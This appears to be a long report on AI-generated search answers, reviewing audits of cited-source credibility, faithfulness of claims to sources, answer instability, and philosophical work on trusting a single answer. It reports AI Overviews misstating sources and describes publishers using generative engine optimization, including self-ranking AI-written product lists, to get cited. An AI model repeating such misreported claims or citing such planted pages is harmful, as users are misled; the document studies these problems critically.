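| Audit and date | Queries | Compared with | Finding |
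|---|---|---|---|
| Aral and colleagues, 2024 and 2025 | General questions and searches | First page of ranked results | Overviews cited fewer high-credibility sources |
| Grossman and colleagues, December 2025 | What named politicians are known for | First page of ranked results | 11.4% of overview sources had medium or low credibility, against 10.6% |
| Xu and colleagues, March–April 2026 | Trending searches, half of them about sport | Every link on the first page, about 32 | Overviews averaged 0.732, against 0.611 |
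| Xu and colleagues, March–April 2026 | The same | Top three links only | Overviews averaged 0.736, against 0.753 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that the conflict with the 2024 and 2025 data could come from the cruder scale used there. A scale with a few broad categories can put a careful newspaper and a partisan one in the same category. But overviews still did much better when they repeated their own comparison with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, so the scale can't be the main reason.

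Social media is a better explanation for the overviews' higher average score. Sites such as Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and YouTube made up 49.9% of the first-page links in the 2026 audit, but only 14.2% of the overviews' citations. If these sites scored about 0.4 and all others about 0.8, a page that is half social media would average 0.60, and an overview with 14% social media would average 0.74. Both figures are very close to the measured averages, although the researchers could score only 49% of the first-page links and 60% of the citations.

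One of their checks supports this. When they limited the comparison to websites that another set of ratings also covered, the average PC1 score rose above 0.82 for both overviews and first-page links, evidently because most of the low-scoring platforms had dropped out. The overviews' advantage shrank from 0.12 to 0.008.

Differences in the queries and dates could account for some of the remaining disagreement. Well-regarded news outlets cover almost any trending sports story, while a general question may lead to a commercial site or personal blog that nobody has rated. Aral and colleagues could match only about a fifth of the sources to a rating, and they counted medium credibility as low. Google may also have improved its selection of sources by 2026, but no audit has tested this by repeating the earlier queries.

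Together, the audits suggest that overviews cite far less social media than a full results page contains, and otherwise use sources of about the same credibility. The most relevant comparison for users is with the top three links, because people concentrate their clicks there. The overview's sources are slightly less credible than those links. Cited sources that don't appear on the first page of results score slightly higher than the other cited sources, at 0.757 against 0.724.

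Credibility comparisons between other AI systems are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues found no general advantage for the six systems they tested, but a few websites dominated the ratings. Wikipedia made up 32% of all the sources they could score, and its rating was slightly below the middle of their scale. Bing scored highest largely because 28% of its rated links led to bing.com, which counts as a credible site. The researchers also found that malicious websites made up 0.23% to 0.34% of the sites each AI system cited, compared with 0.23% for Google and 0.42% for Bing.

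In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) judged individual pages instead of whole websites. They put 100 questions to 12 systems and scored 3,996 cited pages on eight measures, including relevance, accuracy, freshness and whether a page named its author. OpenAI's GPT-5 came first with 89.1 out of 100. Google's top five ranked results came seventh with 79.9, just ahead of three Gemini models with scores between 78.3 and 79.4. GPT-5 did better because its pages were more accurate, more neutral and more open about who had written and paid for them, not because they were more relevant.

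Most of the ranking below GPT-5 is uncertain, since only five points separate second place from twelfth. The scores came from a language model that the researchers calibrated on 45 pages graded by two students. On some measures, its scores differed from the students' by more than half a point out of five. One of the researchers is affiliated with GenseeAI, whose search tool came third. Still, GPT-5's lead suggests that an AI system can choose better pages than a search ranking does, and GPT-5 also had the least overlap with Google's results.

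### Pages written by AI

A person who opens a cited page may find text that another language model wrote. In an audit published in 2026, Allaham and Diakopoulos asked four chatbots 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing. About 16% of the pages were probably AI-written.

| Chatbot | Share of retrieved sources that were probably AI-written |
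|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The true share could be higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts prepared for testing, but it missed about 31% of 105 articles from news sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If it missed the same proportion of the cited pages and never flagged human writing, the true share would be about 23%. That estimate assumes that AI wrote all 105 articles, which the researchers couldn't confirm, and the miss rate may be different for other kinds of page.

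The audit didn't include ranked results, so it can't show whether chatbots cite more AI-written pages than an ordinary search returns. An AI-written page may also be accurate. The greater problem for someone weighing sources is that several such pages may draw on the same material, so an answer that cites them all appears to have broader support than it does.

### One position where the sources disagree

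AI systems also have to answer questions on which their sources conflict. Grossman and colleagues included 1,000 debate questions in their audit, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming. In December 2025, 33.4% of the resulting overviews opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers.

An opening like this is only a rough sign of bias. Some of these overviews may have presented the other side further down, and "yes" may be a fair summary when the evidence is strong. But Gemini seldom opened this way, so whether a generated answer takes a side at the start depends on how the company builds and instructs the system.

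Kirsten and colleagues studied questions that could be answered yes, no or something in between. Across the generative systems, 55% of answers amounted to yes, 19% amounted to no and 26% were mixed. In the ranked results, all ten extracts gave the same kind of answer for only 16% of questions. The researchers conclude that generated answers resolve disagreement that a list would spread over several results.

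That contrast is real, but the 16% figure overstates how much disagreement users normally see. Ten extracts will rarely all agree, even when most do. If each independently had an 83% chance of giving the majority answer, all ten would match only about 16% of the time. Some extracts may also have seemed to disagree because they were too short to include the answer.

The answer can also change when the same search is repeated. In two rounds of tests, the researchers asked the same questions again after five minutes. The overview's answer changed between yes, no and mixed for 17% of questions in one round and 11% in the other. Perplexity's Sonar model changed its answer for 27% of questions in both rounds. When the researchers asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, the first overview correctly answered no. Five minutes later the answer was yes, and it was still yes the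 next day.

Sources change even more over longer periods. The sources an overview used in September 2025 had a Jaccard similarity of 18% with those it used in July or August, compared with 45% for ranked results. Xu and colleagues found a similarity of 16% between the sources of overviews produced for the same trending query on different days in spring 2026. Some of this change is desirable, because new pages appear as a story develops, but someone who returns to check an answer will often find that its sources have changed.

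The audits disagree about whether generated answers also leave out more. Aral and colleagues measured how much the sentences of an overview differed in meaning from one another, and found less variety than among the extracts on a results page. The difference remained after they paraphrased both to remove differences in style. But sentences from one text should be more closely related than extracts from ten separate pages, even if both make the same points.

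Kirsten and colleagues counted topics instead and found little difference on most queries. Google's ranked results covered 78% of the topics they identified, and the generative systems covered between 71% and 78%. Ranked results had an advantage when the query was vague or ambiguous. On the queries where the systems agreed least, ranked results covered 67% of topics and AI Overviews covered 55%. For example, "what is an example of inequality?" could be about income, mathematics or the law, and ranked results can include pages on all three, while a generated answer may assume one meaning.

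### Do the answers match their sources?

Xu and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on this, from overviews they collected in March and April 2026. They checked 98,020 atomic claims from 7,491 overviews against the cited pages.

| Relation between the claim and the cited pages | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| A page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
| The pages support it in vaguer terms | 4.4% |
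| The pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |
| A page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| The retrieved text doesn't address it | 7.0% |

In total, 4.1% of claims conflicted with the cited pages (third and fourth rows). The average overview contained 13 claims, so this is about one conflict for every two overviews. The cited pages supported every claim in 41.9% of overviews and fewer than half of the claims in 2.7%.

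The total of 11.0% could be too high. The researchers didn't collect text from social media, and more than half of the problem claims were in overviews that cited at least one social media page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the total would fall to 5.3%. Weather forecasts could also inflate the total. An overview might report the correct temperature, but the cited page had often changed by the time the researchers saved it. Fewer than half of the claims on climate topics, most of them about the weather, matched their sources.

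It could also be too low, at least for someone who checks a link, because a claim passed if any of the cited pages supported it, even if the link beside the sentence led to a different page. The total also excludes facts the software failed to extract.

Overviews did best on several subjects where mistakes are most serious. The cited pages supported 94.8% of claims about health and 93.7% of those about politics. But the health figure comes from at most 74 overviews on trending searches, so it may not apply to someone asking about their own symptoms. An earlier audit of language models with web access found much worse results on medical questions. According to Aral and colleagues, *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025) reports that about 30% of individual claims lacked support even for a top system. The two audits used different models,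 questions and standards, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much AI search has improved.

### Why a good source doesn't guarantee a good answer

An answer can misreport an excellent source. According to Aral and colleagues, Google's AI results stated in early 2024 that studies had found higher rates of infection and haemorrhage among women who had an abortion. The cited study had found the higher rates among women who did not have one. A reader who recognised the study as reputable would have had more reason to believe the false statement.

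An answer can also report a bad source accurately. On the day of a boxing match in December 2025, Grossman and colleagues searched for "who won jake paul or anthony joshua". The overview named Paul as the winner, although the fight had not yet taken place. Of the several pages it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account made that claim.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the quality of the sources is largely independent of how accurately overviews report them. If so, Google can't fix misreporting just by choosing better pages, and users can learn something about a page from a familiar publisher's name beside a claim, but little about whether the model read the page correctly.

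Suppose that 89% of claims match their sources, whoever published them, and that a careful publisher is right 98% of the time and a careless one 80%. About 87% of the claims that cite the careful publisher would then both match their source and be true, compared with 71% for the careless one. Considering who published the cited sources is therefore worthwhile, but even a publisher that never made mistakes could not raise the figure above 89%. Readers could find the remaining errors only by opening the cited page or comparing the answer with other sources.

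The audit's evidence that source quality and accuracy are independent is less complete than its other evidence. The paper doesn't report a correlation between the two, and its results by topic suggest a modest link. For each of the five topics on which overviews matched their sources best, including health and science, the cited sources had an average PC1 score of at least 0.737. Shopping, technology and education had average scores below 0.69, and only 86% to 89% of claims on these topics matched their sources, even after the researchers removed searches for live information. The differences between topics could have other causes, such as how quickly prices change. They also wouldn't help a user tell a faithful answer from an unfaithful one on the same topic.

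Jin and colleagues argue that source quality strongly affects answer quality, because systems with more accurate sources tended to answer more reasoning questions correctly. The comparison covers only nine systems and 20 reasoning questions, and GPT-4o is a clear exception, ranking fourth for its sources but last for its answers. Good sources probably help a model, but it still has to combine them correctly.

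### How publishers try to get cited

Companies have long adjusted their web pages to rank higher in search results. Some now sell a similar service for generated answers, called generative engine optimization (GEO). Publishers have a financial reason to try it, because the advertisements on their pages earn money only when people visit. Xu and colleagues found that more than half of the pages cited by AI Overviews in spring 2026 carried advertising.

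Audits offer some clues about what might help a page get cited by AI systems. In summer 2025, Zhang and colleagues compared pages cited by AI systems with pages returned by traditional search engines. The pages from AI systems were easier to read, by about four US school grades on a standard formula, and had a slightly deeper page structure. The number of other sites a website linked to also helped distinguish the websites that only AI systems cited. These are only correlations, so a publisher that simplifies its sentences may gain nothing if the system was choosing pages for their content.

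Grossman and colleagues cite experiments that suggest GEO can make a page more visible, including *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (2024), but also work from 2025 that disputes that it works. Success is hard to judge because the sources vary randomly. Measurements by Grossman and colleagues imply that about a fifth of an overview's sources change when someone repeats the same query at the same moment. A publisher that edits a page and then finds it cited may just have been lucky, so a fair test needs many repeated searches and a similar set of pages left unedited.

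Blocking Google's software may have more predictable effects. Websites can use a setting called Google-Extended to stop Google from using their content to train Gemini models and ground Gemini's answers. In December 2025, Gemini cited none of 21 popular publishers that had done so, including the BBC, Reuters and Nature. Google states that the setting does not affect AI Overviews, but sites that used it also appeared less often in overviews' citations than in ranked results. The audit can't show that the setting caused this, since publishers that use it may differ from others in other ways.

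The main concern for users is that optimization can make a page more likely to be cited without making it more reliable. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention brands that publish AI-generated lists of the "best" products and rank themselves first. A supplement company could do the same with a list of remedies for night cramps, and a generated answer could then recommend its tablets and cite the list accurately.

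## Is anything lost if a system weighs the sources well?

If a better system solved these problems, its answers would draw on good pages, report them correctly and sound no more certain than the evidence allows. A user who accepted one would usually end up with a true belief, in less time than it takes to read the pages. Many arguments about whether that user has lost anything are older than generated answers.

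### Answers in place of references

In *Rethinking Search* (2021), Metzler, Tay and colleagues at Google proposed something close to today's generated answers. They argued that people with a question would like to ask an expert, but a search engine only refers them to pages that might contain the answer. Language models could already write fluent replies, but the researchers called them "dilettantes" because they made things up and couldn't point to documents that justified what they wrote. They planned to combine these models with search technology until the result could give expert advice.

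Shah and Bender (2022) rejected the plan in *Situating Search*. Their technical objection was that a language model learns only how words go together, so no reasoning lies behind its answers and nobody should treat it as a trustworthy source. Current models reason far too well for that description, and doubts about accuracy don't apply to a system whose answers are accurate. Shah and Bender also objected that nobody had shown any demand for such a system. However, users gave the AI tool high ratings in the SUV experiment, which suggests that they like direct answers.

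Their main objection would stand even if every answer were true. People often search to find out what their options are, and an answer can be correct without showing them. Someone might type "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The web has relevant pages from local governments, religious and secular charities, and predatory companies. A list of results gives the searcher a chance to see that all of these exist. An answer that recommends one good charity leaves the searcher unaware of the other sources of help and of the predatory companies.

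Potthast, Hagen and Stein (2021), in *The dilemma of the direct answer*, accept that users appear to prefer direct answers, but argue that the drawbacks are greater than they first seem. Potthast described the dilemma briefly in *Conversational Search* (2020), a report on a seminar of 44 researchers. Users gain speed and convenience, but they risk errors and consider fewer possible answers. An accurate system removes most of the risk of error, but users still consider fewer answers. That is a loss only if considering alternatives benefits users in some way other than leading them to the right answer.

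### The case for trusting a better judge

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that people are often more rational when they trust those who know more than when they judge for themselves. Epistemic dependence means believing something because somebody else has the evidence for it. Hardwig believes, for example, that smoking causes lung cancer, but does not personally possess the evidence. The argument has three premises:

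1. People believe far more than they could ever check.
2. Someone without the evidence for a claim can still have a good reason to believe it, namely a good reason to think that another person has the evidence.
3. Experts judge questions in their field better than laypeople do, so a layperson who overrules them will usually do worse.

It is hard to deny that people, including experts, believe more than they can check. Hardwig describes a physics experiment whose data took about 50 person-years to collect. The paper had 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number in it.

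Hardwig defends the second premise by arguing that if it were false, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and the more a society discovered, the less rational its members would become. The argument is strong, but it shows only that some trust must be reasonable, not that trust in any particular source is.

The third premise is the one that threatens the ideal of the independent searcher. In Hardwig's view, a patient whose doctors disagree should not make a diagnosis alone, even after reading up on the problem. Someone who compares ten pages about magnesium is reading up in the same way. Laypeople may raise objections, but only someone with the relevant training can tell whether an objection is any good. Hardwig allows laypeople to refuse to defer to an expert when they have reason to think the expert is biased, lying or protecting colleagues. When experts disagree, he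 thinks laypeople should suspend judgement or admit that they are choosing on some non-rational basis.

As an expert, a search system resembles a well-read doctor who knows which specialists to believe, since it has run no trials of its own. Hardwig accepts such chains of trust, in which one person relies on a second person's judgement of a third. The generated answer adds a link to the chain between the reader and the researchers.

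Some philosophers doubt that software can give testimony, because they think testimony comes from a person. The argument doesn't require software to give testimony. It works just as well if "has good reasons" is replaced with "is reliable", since someone can rationally trust a thermometer.

The argument still has a gap, because the reader needs a good reason to think the system is reliable, and its being reliable doesn't supply one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the example of a driver resting with closed eyes in a parked car who hears someone describe the passing traffic. It seems reasonable for the driver to believe the descriptions, but not after looking up and seeing that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Whether people should trust a source depends partly on what they can find out about it.

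### Goldman's tests for experts

Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, and suggests five types of evidence. The table applies them to search.

| Evidence about an expert | With a ranked list | With a single answer |
|---|---|---|
| The arguments on each side | Each author's own case, for anyone who opens the pages | The system's summary of the arguments |
| Agreement from other experts | A rough count of pages, which may have copied each other | The system's report of how far sources agree |
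| Credentials and ratings from other experts | Names of publishers, and of authors on some pages | Names beside the links the system chose |
| Interests and biases | Often possible to guess from the publisher's name | Clear only if the answer mentions them or the user follows a link |
| Track record | The record of publishers the user knows | Mainly the record of the system itself |

Comparing arguments requires hearing both sides. Novices can seldom tell whether an expert's evidence is true, but Goldman thinks they can notice when one expert has a reply to every point and the other has none. A third party's summary removes much of the exchange that would show this. It also removes the temptation to mistake a quick, polished speaker for a knowledgeable one. Language models write smoothly about almost everything, so the style of a generated answer is an even worse guide to knowledge than a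 speaker's style.

A source's interests are easier for a novice to take into account. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A reader who sees only "studies support the drug" can't allow for this difference. If the system has already allowed for it, the conclusion may be sound, but the reader has to take that on trust as well.

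Track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice can therefore recognise an expert by a series of correct predictions or successful repairs, without learning how the expert does it.

This test can favour a generated answer. A person may use the same search system thousands of times and learn whether the opening hours it gave were right and whether its instructions fixed the washing machine. Few websites in a ranked list will build up such a record with one reader. But the questions people can easily check are mostly simple ones, and success on those is weak evidence of how well a system handles conflicting medical trials. A company may also replace the model, as Google has done, in which case part of the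 record belongs to a system no longer in use. Independent audits can cover harder questions and newer models. A reader who relies on them is using Goldman's third type of evidence, ratings from other experts.

Search engines raised the same difficulty before they wrote answers. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in 2012 that they act as surrogate experts. He proposed judging them by how quickly they provide what people need, whether they put authoritative sources first, and how objective their results are. Miller and Record (2013), in *Justified Belief in a Digital Age*, were concerned that companies keep their filtering methods secret. They argue that people have a responsibility to find out, as far as they can, whether the information they rely on is biased or incomplete, and that how much this requires depends partly on the technology available. On that view, a reader with a list of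 sources directly below the answer has less excuse for ignoring them than someone who hears the answer from a smart speaker.

How much users lose by getting a single answer depends on how well they would otherwise have used these tests. Most users seldom compared sources even when they had a list, and some philosophers doubt that doing so helps laypeople much. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it "extremely unpromising" for them to settle an expert dispute on its merits. Goldman's own conclusion is mixed, since a novice often lacks the evidence to choose between rival experts. Many people therefore lose an opportunity that they rarely took and might have misused, though the loss is greater for those who knew how to use it.

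### When three pages agree

An answer may report that its sources agree but leave out what the reader most needs to know about that agreement. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A reader thinks magnesium is as likely as not to relieve cramps in pregnancy, so the odds are 1 to 1. The reader then finds three pages that say it does. Each page is four times as likely to say so if the claim is true as if it is false, so each multiplies the odds by 4.

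If the authors reached their conclusions independently, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which is a probability of 98.5%. If two of the pages copied the third, they would repeat its claim whether or not it was true, so they add no evidence and the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%.

Goldman proves the general point with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Let *H* be the claim, *X* the fact that one source supports it, and *Y* the fact that a second source does too. The strength of their combined evidence is

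P(*X* and *Y*, given *H*) / P(*X* and *Y*, given not-*H*) = [P(*X*, given *H*) / P(*X*, given not-*H*)] × [P(*Y*, given *X* and *H*) / P(*Y*, given *X* and not-*H*)].

The last fraction is what the second source adds. For a blind follower it is 1/1, so the follower adds nothing. Someone who follows the guru only 40% of the time also adds nothing, as long as that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. The second source counts as extra evidence only if it is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

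Web pages will often fall somewhere in between. Suppose each of the two later pages has an editor who checks the claim independently and repeats it 90% of the time if it is true and 45% of the time if it is false. Each page then doubles the odds that the claim is true, which brings them to 4 × 2 × 2, or 16 to 1 (94%).

Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that its proof makes an illegitimate assumption. One possible exception is a copier who chose carefully whom to copy. If a hospital repeats one charity's advice on its website after rejecting that of five others, its choice is some evidence that the charity is reliable. The proof assumes that the follower follows this particular guru, so it leaves out any evidence the choice provides. This exception doesn't cover websites that copy whatever attracts visitors.

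A system that weighed the three pages well would detect the copying and settle on 80%. But the phrase "sources agree" fits both independent and copied pages, and even a reader who sees the correct percentage can't adjust it without knowing how the pages are related. Suppose she knows that the first page belongs to a supplement company that would recommend magnesium regardless, so she should ignore it. If the three pages were independent, the probability falls from 98.5% to 94%. If the other two copied the company's page, it falls from 80% to 50%, where she started. If the company's page is only one of the copies, the probability stays at 80%.

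A ranked list wouldn't show a reader which pages were copied from others, since copied pages are rarely labeled as such. People who looked up false news stories also tended to take agreement between pages as confirmation. Software can compare the wording and dates of many pages, so it is better placed than most readers to find the original. The answer could then say: "Three pages recommend magnesium in pregnancy, but two of them repeat the first, which belongs to a company that sells it." The reader could work out more from that sentence than from the list.

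Shah and Bender anticipated part of this reply. They argue that flagging a disagreement and linking to both sides isn't enough, because readers also need to know how widely experts support each view and what sort of sources support it. They also warn that placing a fringe idea beside a well-supported one creates a false balance. The sentence about the supplement company avoids these faults, but it doesn't achieve their larger aim of a tool that helps people learn to tell sources apart, because the software has already done that for them.

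The reader also has to trust the system's account of which sources copied from others. Hardwig would say that this adds to her dependence. But this account is easier to check than an overall verdict, because she can open two pages and see whether they match.

### True belief without understanding

Someone can also hold a true belief, for good reasons, without understanding it. Hardwig imagines a leading physicist who says that a quark is a fundamental particle. A listener can confirm the physicist's credentials and accept the statement without knowing what a quark is. Hardwig leaves the reader to conclude either that a person can know something without understanding it, or that the knowledge belongs to the scientific community and no single member has it alone.

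Weighing sources doesn't necessarily produce understanding, which weakens the argument that users lose understanding when they accept a generated conclusion instead. Someone who reads four shops' pages about magnesium may learn nothing about why the trials disagree, whereas a good generated answer could explain it in a paragraph. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, people who read summaries gave shallower advice, which supports the argument, but this result may depend on how much effort people chose to make.

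Ordinary searching has also given people a false sense of understanding. Cardiff University's *What is Google Doing to Us?* describes nine experiments by Fisher and colleagues. In the first two, people who had searched the internet for explanations rated themselves better able to answer questions on an unrelated topic. Further experiments suggested that they were mistaking what they could look up for what they knew. A confidently worded generated answer may well have the same effect, but a list of search results did not prevent it.

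Understanding also matters more for some questions than for others. It adds little when someone is comparing two SUVs' cargo space, but more when, in Shah and Bender's example, someone wants to know which mattress is best. The answer depends on the person's criteria, and first-time buyers may not know theirs until they have looked at several mattresses and their prices. A system can't weigh the sources well for such buyers unless it knows what they want, and they find that out partly by browsing.

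A conversation could teach users some of what they learn from a list of sources. Shah and Bender describe an American who asks for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse without realising that the right number depends on the caller's hospital or insurer. The names of the organisations in a list might reveal this. In 2022 they thought it would take "science-fiction level advances in technology" for a dialogue system to replace a human specialist here. Current chatbots can ask which insurer the person has. The caller learns from such a question what the answer depends on, perhaps more reliably than from a list.

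### Does judgement fade without practice?

If people stop comparing sources, they may lose the ability to do it. Shah and Bender argue that search tools should help people build their information literacy, which includes comparing and evaluating sources. A system that presents finished answers gives people fewer chances to practise these skills.

Users would lose useful practice in weighing sources only if ranked lists had provided it. For most people, they seem to have provided little. High-school students who had grown up with search engines still judged websites poorly, but a short course in lateral reading helped. Teaching therefore seems to matter more than years of ordinary searching, and schools could keep teaching the skill whatever search engines display.

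The worry is more convincing for people who already have the skill and might stop using it. Nobody seems to have followed such people for long enough to find out whether their judgement declines. If it did, the decline would be hard to notice while the answers were accurate, because people would rarely need to disagree with them. When the system made a mistake, people would need to disagree, but by then they might be out of practice.

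### A thousand readers and one answer

A system that weighs sources well can still be wrong, and a mistake in a generated answer can reach everyone who asks the question. Suppose, again as an illustration, that 1,000 readers each have a 10% chance of reaching a false conclusion.

If 1,000 people each have a 10% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, about 100 of them will be wrong. The number will almost always be between 70 and 130, and the chance that most of them are wrong is practically zero. If all 1,000 rely on one answer that is wrong 10% of the time, they will all be wrong 10% of the time and none of them will be wrong the rest of the time.

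Each reader runs the same risk in both cases, so no individual has a reason to object. The average number of people who are wrong is also the same. But in the first case, anyone who is wrong can meet 900 people who aren't, while in the second, no reader disagrees when the answer is wrong.

Whether this matters depends on the kind of harm. If the 1,000 readers are deciding whether to buy magnesium tablets, the harm grows with the number who are wrong. A shared answer that is wrong only 2% of the time would reduce that number from 100 to 20 on average. If they are voting in a referendum, the harm comes when the majority is wrong. That would almost never happen if they judged independently, but it would happen one time in fifty if they relied on the shared answer.

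Real readers were never independent, however, because ranked lists concentrated attention too. Suppose that half of the 1,000 readers believe whatever the top result says, that it is wrong 10% of the time, and that the others judge independently with the same error rate. About 50 people will be wrong when the top result is right, and about 550, a majority, when it is wrong. The list is therefore no less likely than the single answer to leave a majority wrong. Its advantage is that, even then, about 450 people still hold the correct view and can argue for it.

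*Answering machines*, a philosophical article, argues that search engines should meet standards of knowledge that don't depend on whether they satisfy the individual user. Shared error is one reason such standards might be needed, since every user could be content with a system that occasionally misleads them all at once. Including reasons and uncertainties in each answer would help, because some readers would notice a weak step and look further. Competing systems would also help, but only if they made different mistakes, and systems that draw on the same pages may not.

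A company can also correct a shared mistake for all future readers at once, which nobody could do if 100 readers had each made a different mistake. But someone has to discover the shared mistake first, most likely a person who still reads the sources.

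## What control do users keep, and what would give them more?

Users can check a generated answer in at least seven ways. Most of these test what the answer contains, and none can prove that the system left out nothing important.

### Seven ways to question an answer

| What the user does | Part of weighing it restores | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the query | Choosing | That the sources or the conclusion depend on the wording |
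| Ask a follow-up question | Concluding | That the conclusion doesn't fit the user's own case |
| Ask for opposing evidence | Comparing and settling conflicts | Evidence that the first answer played down |
| Open the cited pages | Judging reliability | Misreported claims, and who published the page |
| Switch to the plain list of links | Choosing and comparing | Pages that the answer didn't use |
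| Choose preferred sources | Choosing | Coverage from outlets the user already trusts |
| Report an error | Concluding | Nothing new to this user, who has already noticed the error |

Suppose a search tool generates the answer "Magnesium may relieve night cramps in some people, but the evidence is mixed." A 72-year-old woman who asks "what about people over 70?" may learn that trials in older adults found little benefit, but she will only think to ask if she already suspects that age matters.

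Rephrasing a query takes less knowledge and gives a vaguer result. Grossman and colleagues found that trivial edits changed many of an overview's sources, so a different answer shows that the first was unstable but not which is right. Getting the same answer again is only mildly reassuring, since the system may have made the same mistake twice.

Asking for opposing evidence is more direct, but a language model can produce an objection to almost any claim. Suppose it produces a plausible one for 95% of false claims and 80% of true ones. After getting an objection, a user who had thought a claim equally likely to be true or false should think it 54% likely to be false, because the odds that it is false rise only by a factor of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. The objection's content matters much more. "A review of many trials found no benefit" should greatly reduce the user's confidence in the claim,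 while "some people report no improvement" should hardly change it.

Opening the cited pages is the most direct way to catch an answer that misreports a good source, though people seldom do it. Users can also look beyond the sources the answer selected by using Google's "Web" filter, introduced in 2024, which shows only links. AI Overviews and the first page of results share only about three pages, so the list usually contains several that the overview didn't cite. The list and the overview both draw on Google's index, so neither will include a page that Google has never collected.

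Preferred Sources is a Google setting that lets people name news outlets they want to see more often. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Google adds more inline links across AI Search*, reports Google's statement that the number of people using it has grown more than sevenfold since the start of 2026, but gives no starting figure. The setting affects the carousels of news articles that appear with some generated answers. Gangwar (2026), in *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites*, describes these carousels as giving priority to a user's chosen outlets. Users can therefore influence what they read next, but not which sources the model weighed in writing its answer. People who choose only outlets they agree with may also see less opposing evidence.

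Reporting an error helps later readers more than the person who reports it. According to the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google told the regulator that it uses large numbers of "thumbs up" and "thumbs down" responses to find systematic factual problems. These votes can only draw attention to errors that somebody noticed, and a convincing false answer may get a thumbs up.

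### The missing source

Suppose the magnesium answer leaves out the review of many trials. Checking the citations may not reveal the omission, because the cited pages may all support the text, and a follow-up question may draw on the same sources. A new search might turn up the review and show the user that it was missing. If it doesn't, the user can't tell whether no such review exists or the system missed it again.

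A search that finds nothing should still reduce the user's doubt. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the answer leaves out something important, and her search would find it 60% of the time. If she finds nothing, the chance falls to (0.3 × 0.4)/(0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7), or about 15%. If an equally good, independent second search also finds nothing, it falls to about 6%. But a second search of the same index may miss the omission for the same reason as the first, in which case the chance stays near 15%.

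A user who finds the missing review still can't tell why the answer omitted it, and neither can an outside auditor. Its publisher may have withheld it from Google's AI features. Errors that every available page shares are just as hard to detect, since each source the user opens will confirm the others.

### How design makes checking easier or harder

All seven options take some effort, and the layout of the page determines how much. In August 2026, *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* (Kerns, 2026) reported that some AI Overviews on desktop computers had begun to open fully expanded, ending in an "Ask anything" box that people had previously seen only after clicking "Show more". Google had not announced the change. It made it easier for users to ask the system a follow-up question, but it also pushed the ranked results further down, so comparing pages for themselves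 became harder.

In October, Google announced changes in the other direction (Budaraju, 2026, *More ways to connect with the web from Search*), promising clearer links and more context about sources. It would add more links within the text of AI Overviews and AI Mode responses and place them near the top more often. The company also began testing a section at the top of some AI Mode responses that links to official websites and explains why each could be useful.

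These are Google's statements about its own product. The company spoke of "continued and substantial increases" in links within the text but, as Abu-Fadel points out, gave no figures for how many links there were before or after, or how often people clicked them.

An outside measurement seems to conflict with the promise of higher links. *Google Pushing Links In AI Overviews Further Down The AI-Generated Answer* (Schwartz, 2026) reports data from David Konitzny of Peec AI, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI search. Konitzny found that 76.8% of AI Overviews had their first link in the top third of the text on September 21, but only 51.8% did on November 20. The share dropped noticeably around October 9, before Google's announcement, and again around October 30, after it.

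Both accounts could be accurate. Google's statement also covers AI Mode, and adding links further down an overview would increase their number without raising the first one. Answer length also matters, because Konitzny measured relative position. A link after 50 words is in the top third of a 180-word answer but not of a 120-word one, so the share could fall just because the answers got shorter. The published figures come without a sample size, a list of queries or a rule for overviews that have no links in the text. They are a good reason to doubt that links in AI Overviews moved up that autumn, but not enough to show that Google deliberately moved them down.

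The evidence for another change is weaker. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Placing Citation/Source Icons At Bottom Of AI Overviews*, described a test that moved the icons showing how many sites an overview used from the top of the overview to the bottom. The report rests on one sighting, by the search consultant Brodie Clark in November, and nobody has measured how many users saw the test. Schwartz expects the move to reduce clicks. That is plausible for readers who stop after two sentences, but anyone who reaches the icons can hover over them to see the full list of sources.

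Later in November, Google began rolling out a section called "Dive Deeper" below AI Mode responses. Keverenge (2026), in *Google gives publishers more visibility in AI Mode*, describes it as prominent blue links to related articles, with pictures and short descriptions. The section brings back something like a small list of search results, which helps users choose and compare sources. It is less useful for checking a particular sentence, because a related article may not be the page the sentence came from.

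The test with official websites helps users judge reliability by showing them whose site they are about to open. But an official site isn't always independent. If someone asks whether a brand of magnesium tablet is safe, the official website belongs to the manufacturer. A note on why the link is useful would help more if it also mentioned that the company sells the tablets.

### Designs that return some of the weighing

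Researchers have tested several ways to make people think harder about an answer, though seldom on a working search engine.

The simplest way to give users more control is to have the system express doubt. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions, in most cases showing them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

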